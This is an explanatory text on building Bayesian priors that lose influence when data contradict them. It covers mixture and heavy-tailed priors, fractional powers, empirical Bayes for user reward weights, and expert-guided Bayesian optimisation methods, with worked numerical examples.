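A designer who is usually right but sometimes badly wrong can choose a prior that loses influence when the data contradict it. It keeps most of the benefit of a good guess while data are scarce, and limits the harm of a bad guess as data accumulate. Designers can build such a prior in several ways, each suited to a different fault in the guess. All of them need data that can contradict the guess, so none works in parameter directions that the data don't identify.

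### Mixing a guess with a vague alternative

Molenaar (1980), in *An insurance policy against unexpected data*, wanted to estimate the share of women among the roughly 17,000 students at the University of Groningen. After a long session with a program that asks questions about a person's beliefs, he settled on a Beta(20,40) prior, which is centred on one third and carries as much weight as data from 60 students. He then imagined a random sample of 100 students with only 10 women.

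Bayes' rule would put the share of women at 19% and predict roughly 15 to 25 women in a second sample. Molenaar found this hard to believe. He expected about 10 women again if his prior was wrong, and just over 30 if the first sample was a fluke.

He proposed giving the original prior a weight of 0.8 and a vague Beta(2,2) prior a weight of 0.2. The mixture updates in four steps:

1. Update each prior separately by Bayes' rule.
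2. Work out how probable each prior had made the observed data.
3. Multiply the odds between the two priors by the ratio of those probabilities.
4. Average the two posterior means, using the new weights.

The probability of finding 10 women in a sample of 100 was 0.00014 under the original prior and 0.0057 under the vague one, about 39 times as high. The odds therefore shift from 4 to 1 in favour of the original prior to about 10 to 1 against it, and the estimate falls to 12%. The table gives Molenaar's results for other samples of 100.

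| Women in the sample | Weight left on the original prior | Estimate from the original prior alone | Estimate from the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.94 | 33% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.83 | 25% | 24% |
| 16 | 0.61 | 23% | 21% |
| 12 | 0.23 | 20% | 15% |
| 8 | 0.03 | 18% | 10% |

The mixture automatically reduces the weight of a prior that conflicts with the data, whereas a conflict check leaves that adjustment to the designer. The developer's Beta(2,8) prior, for example, favoured style B although the person had chosen A seven times out of ten. Mixed with a flat prior in the same 80:20 proportions, Beta(2,8) would keep only 31% of the weight, and the probability that the person prefers A would rise from 0.32 to 0.71.

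Molenaar compares the vague part to insurance, with added error as the premium. If Beta(20,40) fairly stated his uncertainty, the mixture raises the expected squared error by 5% with a sample of 100, while ignoring the prior altogether would raise it by 60%. But the mixture's increase reaches 31% to 53% when the prior is worth six times as many observations as the sample contains, which is also when a good prior is most useful. Molenaar advises against mixing in that case.

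### Heavy tails and fractional powers

A Gaussian prior pulls an estimate harder toward its centre the further away the data are. A prior with heavier tails, such as a Student-t distribution, gives distant values more probability, so its influence fades when the data are far from its centre. The table compares a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 1 to a Cauchy prior (a Student-t with one degree of freedom) with a scale of 1. Both are centred on 0, and the data-only estimate has a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 1.

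| Data-only estimate | Posterior mean, Gaussian prior | Posterior mean, Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.8 |

How strongly a prior pulls the estimate toward its guess depends on how steeply the logarithm of the prior falls where the data lie. For a Gaussian, the slope grows in proportion to the distance from the guess, while for a Cauchy it shrinks to about 2 divided by the distance when the data are far away. If the likelihood has heavier tails than the prior, the posterior stays near the guess and the data are discounted as outliers.

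A simpler method raises the prior to a power δ between 0 and 1. This divides a Gaussian prior's variance by δ and makes a prior built from m earlier comparisons count as only δm comparisons. In the earlier example of a 70% preference rate, a guess of 50% weighted as 20 comparisons eventually did harm because the safe limit was 10.5. A power of 0.5 would have reduced its weight to 10, which is within that limit.

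But raising a prior to a fixed fractional power weakens good guesses as much as bad ones. Cutting Molenaar's prior to a fifth of its size, Beta(4,8), gives an estimate of 12.5% after 10 women in 100, about the same as the mixture. After 33 women in 100, when the original prior looks right, the posterior standard deviation is 19% larger with the smaller prior than with the original, but only about 2% larger with the mixture. A fractional power is therefore best for a guess that is roughly right but overconfident.

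### Learning the prior from other people

A developer with data on many users can estimate the prior instead of guessing it, a method called empirical Bayes. Samaniego and Neath's 1996 paper *How to Be a Better Bayesian* treats such related data as a way to improve a prior. The developer estimates each user's reward weight separately, then measures how much the estimates vary. Part of that variation is noise of a known size, and the rest reflects real differences between users. The developer uses the average estimate as the prior's mean and the real variation as its variance. James–Stein shrinkage similarly uses the data to set how much weight the data get.

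Suppose users' estimated weights for length have a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.25, and each estimate has an error variance of 1. The true weights then have a variance of about 0.25. The best estimate for a new user puts 0.25/1.25, or 0.2, of the emphasis on that user's data and the rest on the mean, which cuts the average squared error from 1 to 0.2.

That average hides the users whom the prior misleads. If μ is the average weight, τ² is the variance of the true weights and σ² is the error variance of one user's own estimate, the single-number threshold says that the prior helps a user with true weight θ when

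(θ − μ)² < σ² + 2τ²

In the example, the prior helps everyone within 2.4 standard deviations of the average, or nearly 99% of users if the weights are normally distributed. A user three standard deviations above the average has a true weight of 2.5 but gets an estimate of 1.3 on average, with a squared error 48% higher than their own data alone would give. As each user supplies more data, the prior harms a larger share of users, approaching 16%, but the harm to each becomes negligible.

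A population average can also match no actual user. If 95% of users like long answers and 5% like short ones, a mixture with one component for each group makes more sense than a single Gaussian. Even with the mixture, the prior odds are 19 to 1 against a user being in the smaller group. If a typical comparison goes one way 70% of the time in that group and 30% of the time in the other, it takes about nine comparisons from a user in the smaller group to bring the odds to even, while PRISM users average six dialogues.

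In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) trained a reward model called ICRM to read between 1 and 16 example comparisons before judging a new pair of answers. It outputs a Beta distribution for the chance that someone with the tastes in those examples would prefer one answer to the other. During training, a penalty pulls this distribution towards a uniform one. The penalty has a weight of λ/N for N examples, so it weakens as examples are added. If λ is 1, the loss is lowest when the model gives the winning answer a probability of (1 + N)/(2 + N), which is 67% for one example and 94% for 16. ICRM's accuracy on RM-Bench, a test of reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8% with more examples.

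The penalty pushes the model to be more confident after 16 examples than after one, even if none of the 16 is relevant to the new pair. ICRM's prior about people in general is also hidden in the network's weights and has no stated variance. If a taste was rare in the training data, the network may treat a user's examples of it as noise, and average accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

### Expert advice that fades

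Researchers have studied how to phase out a prior's influence most closely in Bayesian optimisation. This method searches for the best setting of something expensive to test, such as a battery design. A statistical model predicts the result of each untested setting and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. An acquisition function uses both to score how worthwhile each test would be. The experimenter tests the highest-scoring setting, updates the model and repeats. An expert's belief about the best setting can change the scores, so a wrong belief can steer the search away from the evidence against it.

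A 2022 method called πBO multiplies each score by the expert's belief raised to the power γ/t, where t is the number of the current test. Its designers set γ to a tenth of the planned number of tests, so γ is 10 in a search of 100 tests. Suppose the expert thinks setting A is nine times as likely to be best as setting B. This multiplies A's score relative to B's by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, at the first test, by 9 at the tenth, and by about 1.25 at the hundredth. The schedule doesn't depend on the results, so the expert's influence fades at the same rate whether the advice is good or bad.

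Adachi, Planden and colleagues (2023), in *Looping in the Human*, learn the expert's belief from pairwise choices and give it less weight where it is uncertain. If v_f is the variance of the search model's prediction and v_b is the variance of the belief, the belief's weight is

v_f / (v_f + v_b + γt²v_f)

However sure the expert is, this can't exceed 1/(1 + γt²) at test t. With γ = 0.1, the limit is 91% at the first test, 53% at the third and 9% at the tenth. At each test, the expert also chooses between a setting the combined model proposes and one the search proposes without advice.

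Luna Gutierrez, Ghorbanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Meta Bayesian Optimization for Fusion Energy and Scientific Applications*, used this schedule to choose laser pulses for nuclear fusion. A facility can fire only about ten shots a day, so they allowed ten tests. Two physicists made 100 comparisons in about an hour. In simulated fusion experiments, the method found the best pulse in 4 tests, compared with 9 for competing methods. It had also learned from related simulations, so the physicists' advice wasn't the only reason for its success.

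### What a no-harm guarantee leaves open

Adachi and colleagues prove that as the number of tests grows, a search with bad advice comes to do as well as one with no advice, which they call a no-harm guarantee. The guarantee doesn't cover the first ten tests, which may be all a laboratory can run. Luna Gutierrez and colleagues say they use "no-harm" only in this long-run sense. Their method did worse when they drew the comparisons from the worst region of the search space, although on most tasks it still matched a strong method that used no advice.

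Xu, Adachi and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Bayesian Optimisation in Collaboration with Human Experts*, let the results decide how far to trust the expert. Their method tests the setting that the advice favours only if it passes two checks:

- The most optimistic estimate of its value is at least as good as the most pessimistic estimate for the best setting.
- Its result is still uncertain enough, compared with that of the setting the search would choose alone, for a test to be informative.

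The second check stops a confident expert from sending the search back to the same favourite setting. If a setting passes and the method can't yet predict the expert's opinion of it, the expert is asked to accept or reject it. These requests become rarer over time.

Xu and colleagues prove that even hostile advice does not change the long-run rate of improvement, but at their recommended level of trust the bound on the total loss is 25% larger. A guarantee about the rate allows such a constant factor, which an experimenter with few tests would notice.

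Other methods limit the damage from misleading priors more directly. *Successive halving* gives many options a short trial, drops the worse half and repeats. A version in *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) uses a prior to reduce the number of trials, and a misleading prior can't raise that number above a fixed limit. *DisCoMBO* (2026) is designed to detect and reject misleading priors, and in its tests the search recovered over time even after accepting one.

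Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato (2026), in *HAPBO*, use neither a schedule nor a test. They multiply each score by

1 − α + απ

where π is the belief in that setting, from 0 to 1, and α is the trust in the expert, at most 0.9. The multiplier never falls below 0.1, so the belief can't rule out a setting. They prove that, when tests have no noise, a wrong belief makes the standard bound on the search's shortfall at most ten times as large. With the trust of 0.325 that they mostly used, the factor is at most 1.5.

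Fixed trust can still do harm when results are noisy and the system acts on its scores indefinitely. Suppose α is 0.5, and the expert has no belief in an option worth 1 and full belief in an option worth 0.8. Once the system knows the values well, it scores the options 0.5 and 0.8, so it keeps choosing the worse one. Giroux and colleagues prove that the total loss in such a case grows in proportion to time, whereas trust that shrinks like 1/t adds a loss that grows only logarithmically. This may not matter to a laboratory that needs to find the best setting once, because the search still tries the better option, but an assistant would lose 0.2 with nearly every user.

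### From accurate advice to sabotage

Giroux and colleagues also tested how the quality of advice affects a search. They took four mathematical functions with 6 to 15 inputs and wrote a distorted description of each, choosing how strongly it correlated with the truth. A language model turned each description into a belief. Separately, they asked the model to name the best setting from the description alone. The last column shows the score for this guess, where 0% is an average setting and 100% is the best one.

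| Description's correlation with the truth | Belief's correlation with the truth | Average belief in the true best setting | Score of a single guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 86% to 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 6% to 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.14 | −370% to −1% |

The method did better than searching without a prior at all three levels of description quality, but its advantage shrank as the descriptions got worse. With accurate descriptions, the final shortfall averaged 0.048, compared with 0.228 without a prior, although the result without a prior has a standard error of 0.160. Even the poorest descriptions helped, though a guess based on them alone was worse than an average setting.

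The three levels are less distinct than their labels suggest. The language model lost much of the information when it translated the descriptions, and the medium beliefs gave the true best setting more support than the accurate ones did. The guarantee in the noise-free theory depends on that support, so the sweep doesn't cleanly separate good priors from mediocre ones.

Giroux and colleagues tried an adversarial prior, centred on the worst known setting, in 40 tasks of tuning machine-learning models. The search started badly but recovered much of the lost performance within 16 tests. They acknowledge that a misleading prior can still make the search perform worse than an unaided one when there are few tests.

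They also varied the trust in the prior. With a good prior at a trust of 0.9, the final shortfall, measured as a share of the gap between an average setting and the best one, fell from 13.3% to 6.3%. Every trust level down to 0.1 gave about the same benefit, but a misleading prior did more harm as trust rose, so low trust was the better choice on these tasks. Many settings have nearly equal scores early in a search, so a slight preference is probably enough to decide between them.

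### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Fault in the prior | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Usually right, but occasionally far off | A mixture or a heavy-tailed prior |
| In roughly the right place, but overconfident | A power below 1 |
| Learned from people unlike this user | A wider population prior, with separate groups |
| Steers the learner away from contrary data | Fading or limited influence, plus some forced tests |
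| Wrong in an unidentified direction | Comparisons of a new kind |
| Combined with a wrong human model | A better human model, or evidence other than choices |

The remedies in the first four rows can't correct the faults in the last two. In the accuracy-and-length example, one designer was equally unsure of both weights and another was nearly certain that length was worthless. Suppose a developer mixes their priors equally. The developer can learn from the comparisons only that the weights add up to 3, which was 1.9 times as probable under the unsure designer's prior as under the other's. The unsure designer's share of the mixture therefore rises from 50% to 65%, and further comparisons can't move it, whether the true weight on length is 0 or 3.

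The other methods do no better. A heavy-tailed prior yields only to data that conflict with it, and here there are none. If a schedule withdraws the prior, the training procedure determines the weights. Data from other users don't help if those users made the same kind of comparison. A learned correction to a proxy reward has the same limitation.

When the human model is wrong, these methods can make the result worse. The impatient diner valued dinner at 1.6, but a learner that ignored the impatience inferred 0.8. Suppose a designer had correctly guessed 1.6, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and had given that guess a weight of 80% in a mixture with a flat prior from 0 to 2. After 10,000 choices, the correct guess would have a weight of about 0.6%. The mixture reduces the weight of a good prior that conflicts with misread data, just as it does for a bad prior. A developer should therefore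 check the human model before letting the data overrule a guess.

### Eliciting an honest degree of confidence

These methods all work better when the designer's stated confidence is accurate. People find it easier to judge things they can observe, so a developer might ask them to estimate how many of 100 users would prefer the longer answer, and to give a range, instead of asking for a reward weight.

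The way people are asked for a prior affects the answer they give. In *Experimental Investigation on the Elicitation of Subjective Distributions* (2019), 59 students watched the same rapid sequence of numbers and pictures, then estimated how often the number 1 had appeared by saying what bets they would accept. Students who had the procedure explained to them gave an average of 30%, and the others gave 42%. The paper puts the true figure at 23% and concludes that the explanation improved accuracy. But it also reports that 10 of the 26 items were 1s, or 38%, which would make the students without an explanation more accurate. The safer conclusion is that instructions alone can move a prior by 12 percentage points.

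In a second experiment, bets and hand-drawn distributions gave similar averages, but the answers from bets were less spread out. Agreement between people doesn't show that they are right or that their ranges are wide enough.

Molenaar's exercise suggests a good way for designers to test their confidence in a prior. Before seeing real data, they imagine a result that the prior makes very unlikely, work out the posterior and ask whether they believe it. Molenaar was satisfied with Beta(20,40) until he tried this and remembered that he knew little about enrolment outside the social sciences. He and a colleague also showed surprising results to six people who had just chosen their own priors. Most had some doubts about the result, but all six were embarrassed and seemed convinced that simply applying Bayes' rule wouldn't be the best response. A designer who reacts this way should widen the prior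 or add a vague component before the real data arrive.

The developer can also measure a designer's overconfidence by asking similar questions whose answers are already known. If the designer's 90% ranges contain the answer only half the time, and the errors are roughly Gaussian, the ranges need to be about 2.4 times as wide, which makes the variance about six times as large. The size of a prior is inversely proportional to its variance, so a prior the designer counted as 60 comparisons should count as about ten.
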